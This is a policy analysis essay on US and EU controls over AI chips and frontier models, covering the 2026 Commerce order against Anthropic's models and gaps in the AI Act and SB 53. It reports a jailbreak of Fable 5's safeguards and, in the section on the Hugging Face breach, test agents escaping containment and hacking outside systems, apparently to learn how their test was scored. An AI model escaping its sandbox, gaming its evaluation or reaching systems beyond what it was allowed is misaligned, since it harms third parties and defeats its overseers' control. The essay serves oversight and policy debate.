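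The new policy has led to many approvals but few, if any, deliveries. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

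### Renting chips abroad

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this covered a company that only rented computing time. Its published advice suggested that it did not. The bureau had told cloud companies that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the supplier sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

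National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers. In May 2025, BIS warned that catch-all controls could apply to chips used to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The warning concerned weapons and military-intelligence uses, so ordinary commercial rental of computing power continued.

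BIS released an interim rule against the practice on 16 November 2026. Anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in the 22 countries of the US arms-embargo group, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one.

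The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold low, at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster of that size would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in the old threshold for weights. The rule therefore affects customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, though they could refine an existing model or run one for many users.

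The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one. A supplier has to ask the data centre about its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything.

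| Transaction | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips of the H200's class or below, exported from the US to users in China or Macau | Licence; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| More powerful chips to China or Macau | Licence; BIS presumes refusal |
| Covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier reports monthly |
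| Covered chips to the United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless only pre-approved entities take part |
| Covered chips to any data centre renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies | Licence; case-by-case review, with an exception for systems that only recommend products or content |
| Weights of a closed model | No list entry; licence only under the other tests |

The November rule still covers models indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that BIS reads "for an entity" to include a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or supplies AI models for a Chinese company. A chip supplier may therefore need a licence because of where someone else's model is going, even though BIS deleted the entry for model weights in the same document.

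BIS may not have the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate rental. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. This position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice to cloud companies. But US courts generally uphold export decisions, so a company that relied on that advice would be taking a risk by going to court.

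Congress could settle the matter. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

### Answers that contain controlled information

A foreign weapons designer may not need a copy of a model's weights if the model will answer his questions. Export law defines controlled technical information by its content, so a detailed design for a missile guidance system is controlled even when a chatbot writes it.

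The Law Reform Institute, a US research group, tested whether AI models would produce export-controlled information, according to Just Security. Working with a specialist in ITAR classification, the institute asked models from four leading US developers about several kinds of weapon on the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show that the information would help anyone build a weapon. They have also not named the categories, so outsiders cannot check the result.

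It is also unclear who the exporter is. The foreign user receives the information, so he can hardly be the exporter. The institute thinks responsibility most plausibly lies with the company that built the model and gave him access, because it decides whom to admit and which safeguards to install. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

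The exclusion for published information protects the company only in part. A model trained on public documents often repeats what they contain, and the exclusion then applies. But the model can also combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and giving that design to one user does not count as publishing it.

An AI company cannot easily tell which of its model's answers need an export licence. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical data, and whether it needs a licence also depends on the recipient. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. Users can lie about their nationality and location. If the company blocked every subject on the control lists, the model would lose much of its value for engineering and research.

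The institute wants the State and Commerce departments to issue guidance that concentrates on the most dangerous subjects and doesn't demand perfect compliance. It also wants them to consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This addresses the main trade objection, that strict filters would handicap American companies while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot operate without comparable limits. For use inside a company, the institute recommends control plans like those universities and defence contractors already have, with logs of employees' use of the models and checks on who may use them.

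Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. For example, the rules could hinder testing, because a company has to handle controlled biological information to find out whether its model reveals it, and the same rules limit which colleagues and outside testers may see the results.

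Free speech law also favours reading export controls narrowly. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld controls on technical data but read them to cover only data directly related to a specific item on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know or have reason to know that the recipient intended a military use. A developer whose model answers millions of anonymous questions would seldom know that about any one user.

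### Weights that nobody can recall

Published weights are harder to control because their developer cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that users can also bypass a model's safeguards by training it further. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

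In 2024 a bipartisan group in the House proposed the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences to export AI systems that pose serious national security risks, or that someone "could foreseeably" modify to do so. The bill did not become law. To stop a developer from publishing a model, BIS would also have to narrow the exclusion for published software, as the government did for strong encryption in the 1990s.

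The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objected that the bill's wording could cover face recognition in airports and shops. It also warned that universities would need licences for their many foreign students. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that sweeping controls could break up the international teams that build open-source software and make it harder to see where models end up.

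There is also a commercial objection. If the United States shut down its own open-weight development, according to an essay in Just Security, governments, universities and start-ups abroad would build on Chinese models instead. This is persuasive for a model that already has close Chinese rivals, but weaker for one well ahead of anything available to download, since nobody could replace it straight away. The Diffusion Rule drew its line roughly between these two cases.

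A ban on publication would also raise a First Amendment question. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in the 1990s for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A court might still treat model weights as a tool rather than as speech, because programmers can read source code to learn how a program works but nobody can read billions of weights that way.

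Other proposals would still let developers publish models. An essay in Just Security argues for judging each model separately instead of imposing blanket export bans, partly because checking every user's identity would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes bans, but proposes requiring developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before release, while they still have the only copy.

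Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A hosting company can refuse or cut off a suspicious customer, but it has no such power over a foreign government that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers. In that case, US export law can limit only the supply of chips.

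## Can a government use export law to stop a released model?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model after release, and a government can try to make it do so. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The order worked, but it is doubtful that export law gave the department the power to issue one so broad.

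### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair software flaws. US officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the launch.

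Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that let them use the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

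Accounts of what happened next conflict. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. But Fortune also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. If that report is right, Anthropic knew about the complaint before the letter came, even if it did not expect an order.

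The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too.

### How the restrictions ended

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

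| Date (2026) | Decision | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Available to the public | Available to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign access | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts approved organisations | Still off | Back for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement | Still off | Back for approved US organisations |
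| 1 July | Anthropic reopens public access | Back worldwide | Wider access still under discussion |

The export controls lasted 18 days, but the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Rasser dates its return to 30 June, but on that day Anthropic only announced that access would resume the next morning.

Anthropic never released Mythos 5 to the public. On 1 July, it added a notice saying that access to both models is "now restored", but the statement below the notice shows that only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply its other partners, at home and abroad, but was still consulting the government about them.

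### What an "is informed" letter can do

The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice from BIS telling one company that a specified transaction now needs a licence. These letters take effect at once, and BIS doesn't publish them, though it often follows them with a public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025. BIS usually uses them to stop sales of semiconductors or chip-making equipment to particular customers, mostly in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Anthropic letter applied to foreign customers in every country.

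Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS apply the catch-all control on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach them. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

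The military-intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, but the letter covered the whole world. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had some factual basis for concern, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but finds no precedent for such a broad requirement. Commerce could answer that a Chinese agency can open an account through another country. That might justify a worldwide rule for anonymous customers, but hardly one for Anthropic's own engineers, whose identities the company knows.

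Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House have also questioned the procedure. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed the interagency question at a congressional hearing, saying that no such review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to sign off.

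### Is using a model an export?

An export licence can be required only for the export of an item. In its letter, Commerce treated the model as the item. But in export law, technology is always information about some other product, and Mayer Brown points out that Commerce never identified one. Commerce also did not rely on the Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for model weights.

Exporting an item ordinarily means sending or taking it out of the country. When someone in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on the servers and only the answer goes to Toronto. The Commerce Department therefore has to argue that giving access to the model counts as exporting it.

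For foreign nationals inside the United States, the letter relied on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines what "release" means. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item does not necessarily reveal its technology, and potential access alone does not count. A Fable 5 user sees none of the model's weights, architecture or source code, so on the ordinary reading Anthropic has released nothing to that user.

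Giving the weights to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with them, however, probably is a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export law. But the order's restriction on foreign employees could also have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

A hosted model closely resembles other software that customers use over the internet. BIS advised cloud companies in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were all still on its website in June. One, quoted in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, found "no export of software" where customers used a program in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins caution that the opinions depend on their facts and address the duties of cloud providers, not users.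 The restriction to providers does not help Commerce much, since Anthropic is the provider. BIS's November rule on chip rental avoided the problem by requiring a licence for the chips rather than for a customer's remote use of them.

Commerce could reply that access can still give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code, which programmers write, from its object code, the translated version that computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously do this, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The analogy is good, though it will be weaker if distillation turns out to be much easier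 than reconstructing a program. In any case, because distillation takes so many questions, it would more easily justify limits on bulk use than a ban on every foreign customer.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that the models' answers are the controlled technology. If Fable 5 explained how to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could need a licence, just as a missile design written by a chatbot does. The answer would clearly count as "released", because the user receives it. But the letter named the two models, not a class of answers. Until someone asks a question, there is no answer to release, only potential access to one. Rozenshtein says Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal argument would then depend on the disputed technical evidence.

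Anthropic might have invoked the exclusion for published software, which the Harvard essay calls a plausible way to avoid export controls. That argument looks weak, since the company sold access to the model and kept the weights secret. The government also had alternatives, such as sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, but the statute behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The essay considers sanctions an even weaker legal basis than export law.

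Rozenshtein thinks the order had at least a plausible legal framework, while the Harvard essay calls its basis "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use is an export, so the two views are closer than they appear. Commerce had a fair case for requiring licenses for employees to access the weights, but a poor case for requiring them for customers to send the model questions.

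### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the company built its product with Anthropic's models and employed software developers in Canada, who lost access at once. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

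Legion claimed that the order exceeded the powers granted by the Export Control Reform Act and the statute behind US sanctions. It chose these arguments partly because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A company therefore generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not merely that they reasoned badly. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was also concerned about other developers. "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company," he asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

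Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days after the government lifted the embargo. The case ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

### The evidence for the order

The letter cited the danger of foreign military intelligence but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening, the company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, publicly defended the order and claimed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was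 the job of CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, the federal standards institute.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. In its first statement, it had described the flaws as minor and previously known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, several found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, it was no longer possible to keep this particular ability from Chinese military intelligence.

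The company ran these tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon found. The model underlying Fable 5 was far stronger than the ones in the comparison, so an official could reasonably worry that someone else would use a similar technique to get more out of it. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the model's more advanced hacking abilities, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful uses. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

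CAISI also tested both the original and the improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own summary of its examiner's opinion, published on the day the dispute ended. If it is accurate, it undermines the case for the order, because the original safeguards were in place on 12 June.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to partners Anthropic had chosen. Semafor reports that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. They were reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the military-intelligence ground much better, but it would justify only cutting off that partner and perhaps reviewing the others.

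### Remedies short of a shutdown

Anthropic eventually repaired the weakness with a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Commerce could have set a deadline for this repair and left Fable 5 running in the meantime, at the risk that attackers would find the weakness before it was fixed. The administration says it had asked Anthropic for a repair or a pause, and that Anthropic had refused.

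The department could also have written a narrower letter that named the countries and users it was worried about, or exempted Anthropic's employees from the start instead of two weeks later. It could have given Anthropic more than about 90 minutes. BIS's November chip rule gave data centres 90 days to apply for licences. The danger may have seemed more urgent in June, but a few days would have let Anthropic try to separate its customers by location or nationality.

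The order allowed Anthropic to apply for licences, but according to Axios, these had to be individually validated, a procedure meant for specific exports to identified buyers. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so licences could not have kept a consumer service running.

For future cases, Mayer Brown suggests a published control. BIS could set technical thresholds for every developer under 0Y521, its temporary category for items not yet on the regular control list. Companies would then know before a release whether they needed a licence.

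Officials would still need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's evidence. A shared scale could help officials choose between a repair and a recall, but the companies it would apply to should not be the only ones writing it.

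The settlement left much to the Commerce Department's discretion. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic in the letter of 30 June: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

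### A working regime or a missing procedure?

Export control arguably worked as intended. Congress and BIS gave officials powers over unlisted items because nobody can list every dangerous technology in advance. "Is informed" letters let officials act before a public rule is ready. The order took effect within hours, the government lifted it in less than three weeks, and Fable 5 returned with a stronger safeguard. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary reviews set up by Executive Order 14409.

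But BIS had previously used these letters to stop specific goods from reaching specific customers. In June it used one to withdraw a service from the public, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 useful for cyberattacks, a criminal in Ohio could exploit it as well as one in Minsk, yet the order left the American legally free to keep using the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the mismatch to hosted AI, which lets foreigners use a capability without possessing the technology.

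Rasser argues that, even if the government was right about the jailbreak, the real failure was the lack of a trusted process for checking the technical claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. He proposes a security review agency created by statute. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, with protection against arbitrary decisions. That protection matters here because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and some observers suspected retaliation. A published standard applied to every developer would have made that suspicion much easier to test.

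Rasser's reading fits the evidence better. A technical review, a repair and a set of negotiated promises resolved the dispute. The export rules that Commerce cited provide for none of these, but they supplied the threat that made Anthropic negotiate.

That threat may remain effective for some time, even with a weak legal basis. HSF Kramer advises companies that negotiation may produce faster and better results than a lawsuit. This is probably right for a developer losing sales every day. If companies follow that advice, the courts may not get another chance to decide whether Commerce can do this.

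## What do the new AI laws leave uncovered?

Some legislatures have now written laws specifically for frontier models, so regulators there do not have to stretch older rules to cover them. These laws require the most of developers when they release a model and much less while they are still testing it. They leave most military use to the armed forces' own rules. We can see these differences by following one model that a company develops in California, sells in America and Europe, and later supplies to defence ministries.

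The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

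Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of 15 days. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
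|---|---|---|
| Research | Excluded | Developer's own published safety framework |
| Training | Notice to the Commission above 10^25 operations | The same framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights |
| Testing | Excluded, except in real-world conditions; the Commission also claims power over escapes that affect the EU market | Report to the state if a "critical safety incident" occurs |
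| Internal deployment | Duties should still apply to models with systemic risk, according to a recital; other models can be exempt | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Release | Documentation, risk assessment, security, incident reports | Public transparency report |
| Military use | Excluded if the use is exclusively military | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk |

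### Research and training

The AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. A commercial developer relies on a separate exclusion in Article 2(8), which covers "any research, testing or development activity" before the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service.

Large training runs are a partial exception. If a run uses more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the run will pass it. The Commission can therefore find out about a model before its release, but the developer doesn't need permission to train it.

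Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. A large developer must publish a framework for recognising and reducing catastrophic risks, and can be fined for not following it. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and no official has to approve them.

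### The Hugging Face breach

Testing itself proved dangerous in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The tests used AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. On 9 July an agent escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

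Hardwareluxx reports that the agents were searching for the solutions to their test. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. On either account, nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The victim had therefore discovered the attack and made it public before the developer connected it to its own agents.

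Anthropic and Google had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

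### Who could have acted in July?

The AI Act had required developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents since August 2025. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office could only engage informally with developers until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce this requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic did brief the Commission before their announcements, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

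Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Hennis (2026), who writes for a company that sells compliance training, is more doubtful in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

It isn't obvious that the Hugging Face breach counts as a serious incident, partly because of how the term is defined. The definition, included in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, requires a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of fundamental rights law. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents but found no effect on its customers' other models, data sets or software packages.

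OpenAI made a different choice after a later incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesman told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. A reporting duty that depends on the company's own judgement of severity will produce uneven reporting, and regulators will hear least about near misses.

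California's threshold is higher still. SB 53 requires a report if stolen weights or a loss of control cause death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. None of these happened at Hugging Face. The only other trigger is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That might fit some of the agents' behaviour, but a lawyer could easily argue that it doesn't. Even if OpenAI did have to report, SB 53 would only let the state's Office of Emergency Services receive and review the report, not halt a test.

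In July, no AI regulator in Brussels or California had the power to order OpenAI to stop testing. Federal prosecutors can charge people who intentionally break into computers, but that law is awkward to apply when the people running the test did not intend a break-in.

### Does the AI Act apply to tests?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the office judged these insufficient. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has confirmed the requests without naming the companies. She said one question was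 whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step. A company that gives false or incomplete answers can be fined, and the office can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate. So far the Commission has found no violation by either company.

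Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the AI Act, say that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects this in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He says the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

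The wording of Article 2(8) favours the parliamentarians. Its exclusion has one exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Although OpenAI's agents ended up outside the laboratory, OpenAI had not planned a trial there.

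The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would have little purpose if the Act ignored everything before release. The exclusion also applies to each model separately. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on two OpenAI models. If either was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could not easily claim the exclusion for it.

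The Commission's reading therefore has some support in the text, but it requires a link to the European market, and that link is weak when one American company's agents attack another's servers. The reading also applies only after the model has escaped, so the AI Office would have no authority over how a company isolates an unreleased model before a test begins.

### How biology handles dangerous experiments

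Under the July 2026 US policy on hazardous biology, a federally funded scientist may not start a potentially dangerous experiment until the institution's review body has assessed it and the funding agency has agreed.

A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to explain to reviewers how it would isolate its agents and what it would do if the isolation failed. The reviewers might well have missed the flaw that let the agents out, since nobody knew about it at the time. But they could have asked how quickly OpenAI would notice an escape. OpenAI took eleven days after the escape to conclude that its agents were behind the attack.

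The comparison with virology has limits. A private company working on viruses without federal money could also start without review. And AI companies run far more tests than virologists do. No review board could spend up to 90 days on each of Anthropic's 140,000 runs. Reviewers would have to assess whole classes of tests, and would need a way to pick out the few in which a capable hacking model could reach the internet.

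### The ten practices of October 2026

US agencies have so far responded to the test incidents with advice. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten "key practices" for companies that train or test AI agents. The document uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI. National Law Review groups the practices by stage:

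| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor agents for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them from the agents. |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

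Companies should design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They should shut down an agent automatically when it misbehaves and pause similar ones. They should also assess the risks before starting a training run, test or deployment, and proceed only when their leadership is satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs. This process resembles the first step of the biology review, except that the company's own leaders make the final decision.

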